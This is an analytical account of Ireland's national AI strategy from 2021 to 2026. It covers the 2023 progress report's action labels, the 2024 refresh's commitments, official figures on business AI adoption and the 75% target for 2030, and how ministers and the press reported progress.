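# Ireland's National AI Strategy Refresh of 2024 and the reporting of its progress

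## The 2021 strategy and who was responsible for it

Ireland's National AI Strategy Refresh is the Irish government's 2024 update to "AI – Here for Good", its first national strategy on artificial intelligence, published in July 2021. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (DETE), which had led the strategy from the start, published the 31-page refresh on 6 November 2024 as *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024). The department became the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment in 2025 and kept its initials.

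Ireland is a small country with an outsized place in the AI industry, which is one reason to examine how its AI plans turned out. The law firm Pinsent Masons names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies that have made it a strategic hub. The government set out its commitments before chatbots made AI a household subject, and then had to revise them. It listed them as separate "strategic actions" with the responsible departments or agencies named beside them, so outsiders can check whether each body did what it was assigned. They can also use this list to test ministers' own accounts of progress, which have been generally favourable.

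### A promise in a jobs plan

The commitment to write an AI strategy first appeared in *Future Jobs Ireland 2019* (2019), an employment plan that DETE issued in March 2019 under its former name, the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation. The plan promised three strategies to get the most out of digital technology, one each for automated manufacturing, digital policy in general and AI. The AI strategy was to fit in with EU initiatives and guide how companies research, develop and use AI, with the aim of raising productivity. The plan's *Executive Summary* (2019) described a broader commitment that also included research centres and the public sector, and wellbeing as well as productivity.

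The department opened a public consultation on 16 October 2019 and closed it three weeks later. According to its announcement, *Ministers Humphreys and Breen announce public consultation* (2019), the department expected to finish the strategy at the end of that year and launch it in early 2020. The consultation page, *Development of a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists 85 answers to an online questionnaire and seven written submissions. That is a small response for a national strategy, although officials had already consulted state bodies, industry, researchers and civil society groups.

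Ireland launched the strategy on 8 July 2021, about a year and a half late. The Covid-19 pandemic coincided with most of the delay. The Oireachtas (Irish parliament) briefing *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy in a European context* (2021) described Irish AI policy up to that point as "relatively slow" compared with the EU's.

### Principles, headings and strands

*"AI: Here for Good" – Ireland releases national AI strategy* (Pham, 2021) reports that Robert Troy, then the minister of state responsible for digital policy, set out three principles at the launch. Ireland would take a human-centric approach to applying AI, stay open and adaptable to innovations, and ensure good governance so that people had enough trust and confidence in AI for innovation to flourish. It is hard to imagine a government disagreeing with these principles, and hard to say what would breach them.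 The second principle gave later ministers a reason to revise the strategy.

Below its principles, the 73-page strategy had eight strands grouped under three broad headings. Each strand was a theme with its own list of actions. The OECD review *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* sets out seven objectives, which match the first seven strands.

| Heading | Strand | Objective |
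|---|---|---|
| Building public trust in AI | 1. AI and society | Public trust in AI as a force for good |
| | 2. A governance ecosystem that promotes trustworthy AI | Agile and appropriate regulation |
| Leveraging AI for economic and societal benefit | 3. Driving adoption of AI in Irish enterprise | Higher productivity through much wider business use |
| | 4. AI serving the public | Better public services through much wider state use |
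| Enablers for AI | 5. A strong AI innovation ecosystem | High-quality, responsible research and innovation |
| | 6. AI education, skills and talent | A workforce prepared for AI and using it |
| | 7. A supportive and secure infrastructure for AI | Secure data, digital systems and connectivity |
| | 8. Implementing the strategy | None in the OECD's list |

Under public trust, for example, DETE was to appoint an AI Ambassador to promote AI as a positive force. Under economic and societal benefit, DETE and Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that supports Irish-owned companies, were to set up an AI hub where businesses could go first for advice. Under the enablers, the Department of Public Expenditure and the Central Statistics Office were to make more government data openly available for training and testing AI systems.

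These descriptions follow the lists in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *AI – Here for Good: Progress Report on the National AI Strategy* (2023). The report gets two strand names wrong, printing "Government ecosystem" for "governance ecosystem" and "information ecosystem" for "innovation ecosystem". It has no chapter on the eighth strand, which covers implementation.

### Who had to do what

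According to an answer given to the Oireachtas in January 2023, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (DETE) led the strategy overall and was responsible in particular for getting businesses to adopt AI. In May 2023, a minister told the Oireachtas that DETE was leading implementation across government.

Much of the strategy was outside DETE's control. Its lists contain 33 actions, counting a four-part item for the public service as one. DETE is listed first on 14 of them, the department for further and higher education and research on nine, and the Department of Public Expenditure on four. Thirteen actions do not mention DETE. As leader of the strategy, DETE therefore had to ask other departments about progress on much of it.

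Many actions also had several owners. Six departments were jointly responsible for considering how Irish regulators might coordinate on digital matters, and four for setting up an expert group on women's careers in AI. Joint ownership makes sense for problems that cross departmental lines, but it also means that no single official is clearly at fault when nothing happens. The OECD's database of AI policies, the AI Policy Navigator, shows how unclear responsibility could become. Its entry for Ireland gives primary responsibility for implementation to "several ministries" and names DETE, the children's department, the higher education department and Science Foundation Ireland, which was then the main state funder of scientific research. It omits the Department of Public Expenditure, although the strand on public services largely depended on that department.

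A Senior Officials Group on Digital Issues sat above the departments. The Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's department, chairs the group, whose work includes monitoring AI trends and actions, according to the OECD. The same department led the national digital strategy, Harnessing Digital, which the government published in February 2022. A minister told the Oireachtas in January 2023 that this strategy's coordinating structures reported to the Cabinet Committee on the Economy and Investment. From early 2022, Ireland therefore had two overlapping strategies that included AI, each led by a different department.

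### No budget of its own

The OECD found that the government had allocated "no dedicated budget envelope" to the AI strategy. Ministries paid for AI work through their existing programmes, many of which also covered other technologies. The OECD based this finding on a survey and interviews it carried out across EU member states in 2024, and I see nothing in the government's own documents that contradicts it.

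The arrangement makes it difficult to trace results to the strategy, including those of the Disruptive Technologies Innovation Fund, a €500 million state fund for joint projects between companies and researchers. In 2023 DETE reported that 39 of the fund's projects, worth €131.7 million, involved AI, machine learning or robotics. Twelve of those, worth €32.1 million, came from the fund's first call for proposals. *Future Jobs Ireland 2019* dates that call to 2018, so those projects cannot be results of the 2021 strategy. The strategy might have influenced projects from later calls, but the fund was already running and backed many other technologies.

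The figures for research spending have the same problem. The OECD puts Science Foundation Ireland's spending on AI research at €197 million for 2018 to 2023, but more than half of that period came before the launch. It also gives a figure of €15.58 million for digital courses in 2024/25 under Springboard+, a state adult education programme, but does not separate out the AI courses.

The strategy could have had an effect even without money of its own, because it could influence how departments spent their existing budgets. Showing that it did would require knowing what they would have funded anyway. Claims about new institutions are easier to check. If the strategy called for an ambassador and DETE then appointed one, the link between the two is clear enough, whatever the ambassador went on to achieve.

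### The advisory and support bodies

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (DETE) appointed Dr Patricia Scanlon as Ireland's first AI Ambassador in May 2022, after an open call. Scanlon founded SoapBox Labs, which makes voice technology for children, and according to DETE had worked in speech recognition and AI for more than 20 years, including at Bell Labs and IBM. Her role, which was designed to be partly promotional, was to lead a national conversation about AI and stress an ethical approach to it.

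The Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum dates from the same month. Chaired by a minister of state, it brings company representatives and technology experts together with officials to advise on how businesses can take up AI and other digital tools. It was still meeting in April 2026, and the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's minutes, *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 April 2026* (2026), list people from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Stripe alongside business associations.

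The AI Advisory Council was not among the actions of 2021. DETE announced the plan for it in the 2023 progress report, and the council first met in January 2024, with Scanlon as chair. Its members are unpaid experts from fields such as law, business, the social sciences and civil society. The Government of Ireland's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* lists three functions for it: answering government requests for advice, advising on subjects it chooses, and speaking in public to explain and promote trustworthy AI. DETE provides the secretariat. Being able to choose its own subjects matters most for the council's independence, because otherwise it could not raise matters the government preferred to avoid.

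CeADAR, the national centre for applied AI, trains companies' staff, helps firms try out a system before they invest, and puts them in touch with sources of finance. It receives about €2.95 million a year, by the OECD's figures, as part of a programme of technology centres run by Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland, the agency that attracts foreign investment. CeADAR also became the AI hub that the 2021 strategy had called for, as part of an EU-wide network of digital innovation hubs, and receives a further €1.9 million a year for that role.

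The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) writes and promotes technical standards, which turn general aims such as trustworthiness into requirements that a developer can check a product against. The 2021 strategy made it responsible for publishing a roadmap for AI standards and assurance. The NSAI led a "Top Team" of business and academic representatives that developed the roadmap. The 2019 jobs plan had also promised a Top Team on AI, but with the broader commercial purpose of helping enterprises use AI to improve their products and services.

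### What changed after 2021

Generative AI was one of two developments that overtook the strategy. It produces text, images, audio, video or software, usually in response to a request in ordinary language. The AI that Irish public bodies already used was "narrow", meaning that each system did a single task, such as forecasting the weather or predicting disease in cattle herds. The first widely available chat interface to a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce its own, appeared in November 2022, sixteen months after the strategy's launch.

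The EU AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places detailed requirements on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit decisions. Most everyday business tools face few or no obligations. In 2021 the Act was still a proposal, so the strategy could commit Ireland only to taking part in the negotiations.

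The main dates run as follows:

- 8 July 2021: the government launches "AI – Here for Good".
- 9 August 2023: DETE publishes its progress report. This is the date that the minister gave the Oireachtas in November 2023; the OECD puts publication in July.
- 6 November 2024: DETE publishes the refresh.
- 18 February 2026: the government publishes Digital Ireland, a combined digital and AI strategy to 2030 under the Department of the Taoiseach, which takes over much of the refresh's agenda.

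## How progress was reported and measured

DETE published a progress report on the 2021 strategy on 9 August 2023, two years and a month after the launch. The report covers the strands in order. Each strand's chapter has a table that lists the strategic actions and the bodies responsible, and marks each action as complete, in progress or outstanding. A few pages of narrative describe the grants, courses, committees and research projects that departments regarded as progress. The last chapter sets out next steps.

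DETE did not add up its own labels. The tables contain 33 actions, and departments had completed eight of them, or about a quarter.

| Strand | Complete | In progress | Outstanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and society | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2. Governance | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 3. Adoption in enterprise | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4. AI serving the public | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Innovation | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
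| 6. Education, skills and talent | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 7. Infrastructure | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All seven strands | 8 | 24 | 1 | 33 |

The report skips the eighth strand, so readers cannot tell from it whether the arrangements for running the strategy worked.

Most of the completed actions are things a government does once. DETE had appointed the AI Ambassador, set up the advisory forum, held a youth assembly on AI and joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that promotes responsible use of the technology. CeADAR had become the AI hub. The standards authority had published its roadmap, only a month before the report came out, and an expert group had published a review of skills needs. Science Foundation Ireland had extended its competitions for socially useful AI research. The objectives of the strands concerned were for people to trust AI more and for more firms to use it,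 and none of these actions measures either.

Two of the 24 actions labelled "in progress" begin with the words "continue to", and it is hard to see how they could ever be finished. Five others ask a department or board only to "consider" something, such as how AI might fit into policy on digital learning. After two years, DETE had not marked any of the five complete. It may even have understated progress on coordination between regulators, an action that was to form part of the forthcoming national digital strategy. By August 2023 that strategy was 18 months old, and groups of senior officials and of regulators had been meeting since the middle of 2021.

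DETE did not define the labels or give deadlines. Only the skills review had a delivery date in its wording, which was 2021. The expert group published the review in June 2022, and DETE marked it complete without mentioning the delay. The narrative does not cover the plan to consider AI in a review of equality legislation or the review of employment permits for people with AI skills, though DETE marked both as in progress. It also gives no reason why the one outstanding action, a mapping of Irish AI research and innovation, had not happened.

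### Checking the labels against the text

DETE marked the action on the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum as complete. The forum existed, so the label is correct if the action was only to establish it. But the action has four lettered parts, which the forum was to help bring about: an assessment of the AI resources that the state offers businesses, a programme of funding and advice, an awareness campaign, and a national AI cluster or platform to bring multinationals and smaller firms together. The table lists these parts as "actions" and assigns them to DETE and four agencies or groups of agencies. In the closing chapter, DETE wrote that it would "evaluate the potential for an AI cluster", so at least one of the four parts had barely begun.

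DETE's "in progress" label for the expert group on women's careers in AI is harder to defend. The group was to write an action plan, but according to the narrative it "has not yet been established". The narrative instead cites general schemes for women in science and technology, which may well be useful but are not the group or its plan. If DETE had labelled the action outstanding, as it did the research mapping, the tally would have been eight complete, 23 in progress and two outstanding.

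The Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine worked with IBM on a machine-learning model to forecast which cattle would catch bovine tuberculosis, a disease whose eradication programme costs about €100 million a year. They built the model using a sample of 6.8 million test results. According to the report, the model was right about "the TB status in 385 days of 10,940 test positive cattle", as well as about 2,114,368 animals that tested negative.

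The sentence is garbled, but "385 days" is most likely the length of the forecast. *The Irish bTB eradication programme*, a review of the state's work against the disease, describes a machine-learning model that draws on the same animal health database and forecasts each animal's risk over 180 to 380 days. The sentence could also be read as 385 correct predictions among 10,940 infected animals, but that is probably a misreading, as 3.5% would be a poor result to present as a success.

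Even so, the sentence does not show that the model works. If the two large numbers are the animals that the model classified correctly, DETE left out how many it got wrong. If they are all the animals in the test, only about one in 200 was positive, and a model that labelled every animal healthy would have been right 99.5% of the time. The sentence leaves out what share of the infected cattle the model detected and how many healthy ones it flagged by mistake, both of which a vet would need to know.

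Separate research by Stanski, *Machine learning for livestock disease surveillance*, gives some idea of what is possible. Models trained on Irish test data from 2016 to 2018 scored 0.83 for forecasts 183 days ahead and 0.72 for forecasts 365 days ahead, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance at ranking infected animals above healthy ones and 1 is perfect. That accuracy is useful, though well short of certainty. Information about the herd contributed more than information about the individual animal, which suggests that the herd classifications already in use were good predictors too.

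DETE listed the cattle model under "Examples of AI at work in the Public Service", although the agriculture department said it still had to check the model against recent data and try it out with vets. The only other example was a health service project to extract information from kidney patients' notes. The project had received its funding that year, and DETE could list only the outcomes it expected.

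The confusion continued after publication. In November 2023 the agriculture minister told the Oireachtas that his department used AI for "predicting the likelihood of TB outbreaks". A department spokesperson then said the work was "still at the research stage", according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Department looks to AI for TB programme*.

### What ministers told parliament and the press

Ministers also reported on the strategy in parliamentary answers, which mostly left out the unfinished actions. In an answer in May 2023, the minister reported "substantial progress" and listed seven achievements, all from DETE. Five were actions that DETE would mark complete that August. The others were an €85 million fund to help businesses adopt digital technology and DETE's part in international negotiations on AI rules. After the report was published, another answer listed four achievements from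 it, all completed, and left out the fact that most of the actions were unfinished.

Dara Calleary, the minister of state responsible, made a more careful claim at the report's launch. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Minister Calleary publishes progress report on National AI Strategy* quotes him as seeing "excellent progress so far in putting the building blocks in place". The ambassador, forum, hub and standards roadmap support this claim, since all were meant as foundations for later work. But the principles for trustworthy AI in the public service and the guidelines for ethical data sharing were also meant as foundations, and departments were still working on both. Calleary also called Ireland a "front runner" in publishing a strategy, which is hard to reconcile with a launch 18 months behind schedule.

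The press did little to test these claims. The Irish Times' *AI to pose ‘many unpredictable challenges’ for government, strategy report says* focused on the planned AI Advisory Council and repeated Calleary's assessment. eolas Magazine's *AI strategy* went a little further by reporting the labels for the first strand, where three of the five actions were complete, and judged that departments were taking important first steps. It also predicted that new rules and guidance on AI would probably force an overhaul of the strategy, as they did within the year.

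### The digital strategy's reports and the OECD's review

The Department of the Taoiseach published the first two progress reports on Harnessing Digital, the national digital strategy, in December 2022 and on 10 January 2024. Each covered a year's work on business, skills, infrastructure and public services, so AI was one subject among many. On AI, the highlights in the department's *Publication of Harnessing Digital* (2024) mostly repeat what DETE had already announced, namely the hub, the forum's renewed membership and the new advisory council. Almost 300 businesses had been approved for money from the €85 million fund, but the department did not specify how many wanted it for AI.

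The same statement gave a more candid account of results than DETE's had. It acknowledged that, according to the EU's index of digital performance, Ireland could speed up business adoption of AI, cloud computing and big data. Harnessing Digital had numerical targets and an external measure, which make a shortfall harder to overlook. DETE's labels recorded whether departments had acted, and a strategy can do well by that measure even if very few businesses change what they do.

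In 2025 the OECD published a review of AI policy across the EU, with a separate note on each member state, based on its 2024 survey and interviews. The OECD assessed policy against the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, a joint programme of the European Commission and the member states. The note on Ireland mostly lists programmes, with their starting dates, aims and funding where known. Funding is often entered as "not reported". The review did not reassess the 33 Irish actions or give them new labels.

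Some details in the Refresh show progress after the 2023 report. The state's fund for disruptive technologies had by then backed 46 projects involving AI or robotics, worth €162.5 million, up from the 39 that DETE had counted. The government had issued interim guidelines on AI for the public service, and about 120 public employees had completed a 12-week certificate in the subject. But Springboard+, the adult education programme, offered only three AI courses in 2023, with 78 places in total, down from the four courses DETE had counted for 2022.

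The OECD's mild overall assessment found that Irish policy was adapting to new challenges, that many projects applying AI in particular sectors were still pilots, and that few climate projects were in the pipeline. Much of the information must have come from the officials who ran the programmes, which weakens the assessment as a check on the government's claims and makes it better evidence of which programmes existed than of whether they worked.

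The 2023 report seems to be the only progress report devoted to the AI strategy. The OECD mentions no similar report between it and the refresh of November 2024. The refresh set new actions rather than reporting on old ones, and from 2026 the government included AI in its reporting on Digital Ireland.

### A target with more than one meaning

The clearest test of results is a 2030 target from Harnessing Digital. In his foreword to the 2023 progress report, Calleary described it as a "very ambitious target of 75% of enterprises in Ireland using AI". Other official wordings combine AI with cloud computing and data analytics.

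The broader wording is probably the original. The Department of the Taoiseach says the targets in Harnessing Digital are in line with the EU's Digital Decade programme for 2030. The EU's 75% target covers cloud computing, big data and AI, and a business counts towards it if it uses any one of them.

How close Ireland is to the target depends on which wording of the target is used. The Central Statistics Office's *Digital Sustainability and Artificial Intelligence Adoption* reports that 73% of enterprises paid for cloud services in 2025. That figure includes firms that pay only for online email, so a stricter definition of cloud use would lower it. If using any one of the technologies is enough, Ireland was within two percentage points of the target five years early, or had already passed it. If the target is for AI alone, the figure was 20.2%. If a business must use all three technologies,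 the share was at most 20.2% and probably lower.

Calleary's version therefore turned a target that Ireland could expect to meet into one it will struggle to meet. That version is also more useful for judging an AI strategy, because the use of online email does not indicate whether the strategy worked.

### How many businesses use AI

The Central Statistics Office found that 8.1% of enterprises used AI in 2023, the year of the progress report. The share rose to just over 15% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025, according to the latest official figures, which the office published in *Information Society Statistics* (2026) on 6 February 2026.

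The most common type of AI in 2025 was data mining, which 10.8% of enterprises used, followed by software that generates language, at 9.3%. Enterprises most often used AI for administration. A firm counts towards the 20% if it uses AI "in some capacity", so one that uses a chatbot for its letters can count the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. This makes the 20% a generous measure of how far AI has changed Irish business. Some observers still thought it was low. *Are Irish companies artificial intelligence sceptics?* (2026), a business column in The Irish Times, took it as a sign that the market might be smaller than the big technology companies would like people to believe.

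Size makes a large difference:

| Enterprise size | Share using AI in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Small (10 to 49 people) | 17.2% |
| Medium (50 to 249 people) | 28.6% |
| Large (250 people or more) | 57.7% |
| All enterprises | 20.2% |

In 2024, 51% of large firms already used AI, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Information Society Statistics* for that year. But small firms are so numerous that they largely determine the national figure, which would hardly change even if every large firm adopted AI. Meeting a 75% target for AI therefore depends mainly on small firms. The figures exclude businesses with fewer than ten people.

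Surveys from 2026 suggest that the divide has persisted. A skills report covered in The Irish Times' *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace* (2026) warned that the divide could produce a two-speed economy. The Small Firms Association, a business lobby, found a "significant gap" between basic and strategic use of AI. Fewer than one in five small firms had built AI into their business models, and 31% of the companies not using it blamed a lack of technical expertise, according to The Irish Times' *Fewer than one in five small firms have built AI* (2026). Advice and training like CeADAR's are a sensible response, provided that enough small firms know about them.

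Ireland was average by European standards. The EU figure for 2025 was 20.0%, while Denmark reached 42.0% and Finland 37.8%. Ireland's result fell short of the 2021 strategy's aim of making the country an international leader in using AI. The many AI companies in Ireland had evidently not raised the average Irish firm's use of AI above that of its European counterparts.

To reach 75% in 2030, the share of Irish enterprises using AI would need to rise from 20.2% in 2025 by about 11 percentage points a year. It rose by an average of about six points a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, roughly half of enterprises would be using AI in 2030.

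A straight line may be too pessimistic, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster. Reaching 75% requires proportional growth of about 30% a year, which is roughly what Ireland achieved in 2025. That rate will be difficult to sustain as the remaining firms become harder to persuade. A much bigger jump is possible. The share of Finnish enterprises using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a single year, to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). However, Finland started well ahead, and Ireland would need strong growth for five consecutive years.

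Commercial surveys show much higher adoption. *Ireland leads Europe in AI adoption* (Kitson, 2026) reports a finding by Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud and AI services, that 65% of Irish companies were using AI in 2026, the highest rate in Europe. Growth since 2025 could explain part of the gap with the official figure of 20% for that year, but Amazon's own figure for 2025 was 45%, still more than double the official one. The two surveys must differ in which firms they reached or in what they counted as use. The official series is the better guide to the target because the statistics office has no commercial interest in the result and its figures can be compared with those of other EU countries.

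## What the 2024 refresh changed, and why

*Refreshed National AI Strategy*, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's launch statement of 6 November 2024, gives two reasons for updating the strategy. The first is that ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the AI technology available to consumers and businesses since late 2022. The second is that the EU AI Act had come into force in summer 2024, so the limits of regulation were now clear.

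Both reasons appear in the refresh. In the strand on enterprise, DETE called the first widely available chat interface "a step change" in how accessible and useful general-purpose AI was, though it did not name ChatGPT. Only two of the 35 actions mention generative AI. One is a study of AI's effects on the economy, and the other is DETE's part in OECD research on the skills that SMEs need. The Act influenced the commitments more clearly. Three actions name it, and it requires a fourth, the regulatory sandbox. It also explains the timing better, since the refresh came two years after ChatGPT but only three months after the Act entered into force.

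The government originally planned to review the strategy and update its action plan every year, according to *The National AI Strategy in a European Context* (Lewis, 2021). On that schedule, the 2024 version would have been the third update, but it was the first, as Irish Legal News reported in *National AI strategy refreshed for first time*.

The refresh also came just before a general election. The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, dissolved two days after the launch, and the country voted on 29 November. Governments often publish finished documents before a campaign, and nothing in the text shows that the election affected its contents. But the timing left almost all of the work to the next government. The two main governing parties returned to office, and Peter Burke remained enterprise minister. Dáil Éireann's *Maximising Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a debate that February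 in which Niamh Smyth, the new minister of state and the first to have AI in her title, presented the refresh as current policy.

### The main commitments

The refresh has 35 lettered actions in seven strands: three on society, four on governance, nine on enterprise, six on public services, five on research, five on skills and three on infrastructure. DETE is the first-named owner of 13 actions, the Department of Public Expenditure of seven (up from four in 2021) and the higher education department of five. Fourteen actions do not involve DETE.

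Action 2A commits DETE, other departments and the future regulators to making Ireland "a leader in the effective implementation" of the AI Act. The most pressing problem was that Ireland did not yet have those regulators. In *Ireland*, an update for the law firm Bird & Bird, Kilroy described the refresh as a road map for carrying out the Act, but noted that the government had not announced which authorities would enforce it. The refresh does not name them either, so "road map" overstates how much it specifies.

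The commitment to a sandbox is more definite. In 2021 the government only asked state bodies to investigate the idea, and two years later the standards authority was still watching an EU pilot. Action 3H makes DETE, Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland responsible for establishing one, to give investors legal certainty and help regulators learn. The government had little choice, because the Act as adopted required every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by August 2026. DETE mentioned neither the obligation nor the date.

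Two actions address slow adoption among small firms. DETE and business groups were to run a national campaign on the benefits of AI and the state support available (3C). DETE and the two enterprise agencies were also to "examine options" for expanding CeADAR into a national centre large enough to support businesses of every size (3F). CeADAR was then working on a modest scale, and its new accelerator programme had room for 12 companies. DETE had doubled the state's Grow Digital voucher to €5,000 and opened it to all firms with up to 50 employees. Firms can spend the voucher on payroll software or online booking as well as AI, so high demand would not necessarily mean that more firms were using AI.

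Several actions were meant to fill gaps in the government's knowledge. DETE was to commission a study of AI's likely effects on key sectors, together with the AI Advisory Council and the National Competitiveness and Productivity Council (3A). Making the AI Advisory Council an owner of this action is in tension with its independence, since it might later have to advise on the study's quality. The government was also slow to commission the study. In 2021 Lewis had rated the first strategy against 17 areas of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI and given the lowest mark to five: health, robotics, law enforcement, transport and agriculture. He urged the government to move quickly to sector plans, with health and agriculture first. Three years later it was still commissioning research, and the refresh does not name the departments of health, agriculture or transport as owners of any action.

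The Expert Group on Future Skills Needs was to update its AI skills study, published five months before ChatGPT appeared (6A). The higher education department was to lead a review of the high-performance computing that researchers and firms need, then carry out the recommendations (7A). Large AI models need far more computing power than most Irish organisations have, and DETE saw shared EU supercomputers as one way to provide it.

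DETE thought Ireland's AI research centres were excellent but too fragmented. It proposed a National AI Research Nexus to give existing centres a "unified identity" through partnerships and collaboration agreements (5A). The higher education department shared responsibility for the nexus with DETE, Enterprise Ireland and Research Ireland, the successor to Science Foundation Ireland. DETE did not propose a new institute or set aside money for the nexus. It also dropped the mapping of Irish AI research, the one action it had marked outstanding in 2023, although a map of the centres would have been a sensible first step.

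The Department of Public Expenditure was to publish guidelines for the responsible use of AI in the public service (4A) and create "a safe space" where staff could experiment with AI (4C). Interim guidelines already existed. The government had promised in January 2024 that all AI in the public service would meet seven ethical requirements drawn up by an EU expert group, and the new guidelines were to take account of the AI Act as well. The refresh does not specify whether the safe space would be a set of approved tools, a set of rules or something else. Staff probably needed some encouragement to experiment. When a deputy asked departments in January 2025 how they used AI, DETE's reply opened with a policy warning its staff about the risks of generative AI.

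Under Action 7B, the environment department and DETE were to plan grid investment so that Ireland could supply large energy users "in the medium term", and to consider parks that would place such users beside renewable power. A Labour deputy told Dáil Éireann that data centres took more than a fifth of the country's electricity and could take up to 30% within a few years. The refresh contains neither figure. DETE acknowledged that data centres use a lot of energy, but stressed that their steady demand could attract investment in wind power. The refresh's executive summary lists support for building data centres among the strategic actions, but none of the 35 actions mentions data centres by name.

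### Compared with the 2021 actions

| Change | 2021 strategy | Refresh |
|---|---|---|
| New | No equivalent action | Study of AI's effects on economic sectors (3A) |
| New | No equivalent action | National AI Research Nexus (5A) |
| New | No equivalent action | Computing review (7A) and energy for large users (7B) |
| Strengthened | Investigate regulatory sandboxes | Establish one (3H) |
| Strengthened | Take part in talks on EU rules | Lead in implementing the AI Act (2A) |
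| Strengthened | Publish a roadmap for AI standards | Implement the roadmap (2C) |
| Carried over | Tell businesses about state support for AI | National campaign for SMEs (3C) |
| Carried over | Expand AI training for workers | Expand digital training (6E) |
| Absent | Consider AI in the review of equality law | None |
| Absent | Hold an AI open data challenge | None |
| Absent | Set up an expert group on women's careers in AI | None |

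The refresh carried over some work from the action on the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, which DETE had marked complete in its 2023 progress report. The awareness campaign returned as 3C, and support for businesses as 3D. The refresh replaced the planned AI cluster with a much weaker commitment for the enterprise agencies to "tap into" the expertise of multinationals (3E).

The four actions in the infrastructure strand in 2021 were all about data, and included opening government datasets to AI developers and setting standards for sharing data ethically. The refresh replaced them with three actions on computing, energy and cybersecurity. This is a reasonable response to generative AI, which needs a lot of computing power. But DETE also wrote that existing data would be "critical" to AI's development, and left the details for the public service to a separate data strategy.

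The reduced focus on equality is harder to explain. The children's department, which was also responsible for equality, had a named role in four actions in 2021 and has none in the refresh. The updated skills study was still to consider women's participation in light of EU targets. DETE gave no reason for dropping the expert group, which departments had never set up, or the review of AI's implications for equality law.

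The government's publicity overstated how much of the refresh was new. The launch statement lists six "new measures", but one updates the 2022 skills study and another expands existing training schemes.

### Owners but no deadlines

Every action in the refresh has at least one named owner, as in 2021, but none has its own completion date. The closest are two actions tied to plans with dates. Enterprise Ireland is to focus more on AI in a five-year strategy starting in 2025, and AI literacy is to be added to an education plan that runs to 2028. Only one action in the 2021 strategy had a date.

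About a dozen actions would produce something an outsider could look for, such as a study, a set of guidelines or a sandbox. Many of the others describe continuing activity. Four are to "raise awareness", and others are to "continue to" provide support, "promote" participation in EU programmes or "encourage" researchers to join international ones. These may be worth doing, but a department could claim to have fulfilled them after a single event.

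The refresh also lacks numerical targets for its actions. DETE repeated the 75% target for 2030 in its broader wording and the national digital strategy's target for 90% of SMEs to reach a basic level of digital use, but it did not explain how much any of the 35 actions should contribute to either. Most of the sums it mentions belong to existing programmes. The largest is €750 million for electricity infrastructure, mainly to support offshore wind. The government would presumably have needed this infrastructure even without an AI strategy.

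The 2024 refresh dropped the 2021 strategy's eighth strand, on implementation. DETE did not replace it with a reporting schedule or name a body to check progress across departments. The refresh describes successes, including the ambassador and the AI hub, but has no table showing what became of the 2021 actions. Readers have to compare the two lists of actions themselves to find out which unfinished ones the government had abandoned.

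### Regulation and risk

DETE presented regulation largely as a way to get more people to use AI. It argued that clear rules would give businesses certainty and that public trust would make adoption easier. Dara Calleary, then the minister of state responsible, similarly wrote in his foreword that the government had to address concerns about AI's risks, "both real and perceived", so that Ireland did not miss opportunities. DETE also counted falling behind competitors among the risks for businesses.

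To reassure businesses, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (DETE) wrote that the AI Act would place "few, or no, obligations" on most firms that use AI to improve their productivity. This is broadly right for tools such as transcription or stock control. But a firm's duties depend on how it uses AI, and even a very small firm takes on serious ones if it uses AI to screen job applicants. DETE also promoted a CeADAR course on building chatbots. Under the Act as adopted, a firm that builds a chatbot for its customers must make sure they know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The Act also required firms using AI, including low-risk systems, to take steps to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, so "few" is a safer description than "no".

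Ministers simplified the message when they repeated it. Smyth told the Dáil that only systems that could pose high risks would be subject to the Act's rules, which left out the requirements for medium-risk uses mentioned in the refresh. The 2023 progress report had included a reminder that existing Irish and European law would continue to apply to AI. DETE left that general reminder out of the refresh, although data protection and equality law can affect a business whose AI system falls outside the Act's stricter categories.

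The EU-wide technical standards that accompany the AI Act are voluntary, and following them is one way for a developer to show that a system meets the Act's legal requirements. DETE wrongly wrote that developers and users of AI systems would have to comply with these standards, an error that matters to a small company trying to work out what it must pay for.

The refresh otherwise treats risk narrowly. It covers cybersecurity, and the National Cyber Security Centre was to assess the dangers of greater AI use (7C). It contains no action on deepfakes or worker surveillance, both of which deputies raised in the Dáil. It also does not cover the Act's separate rules for makers of powerful general-purpose models, possibly because the European Commission enforces them, although several of these companies have offices in Ireland.

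### What it promised workers

By 2024, ministers had become more cautious about AI's effect on jobs. At the launch of the first strategy in 2021, the then Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, said AI was not a threat to jobs, according to *State action needed on artificial intelligence* by the trade union Fórsa. The union responded by calling for strong state measures to share the benefits. In the refresh, DETE wrote that AI was likely to affect about a third of employment in Ireland and would often complement workers instead of replacing them. It added that this "will not happen automatically" and would require new skills.

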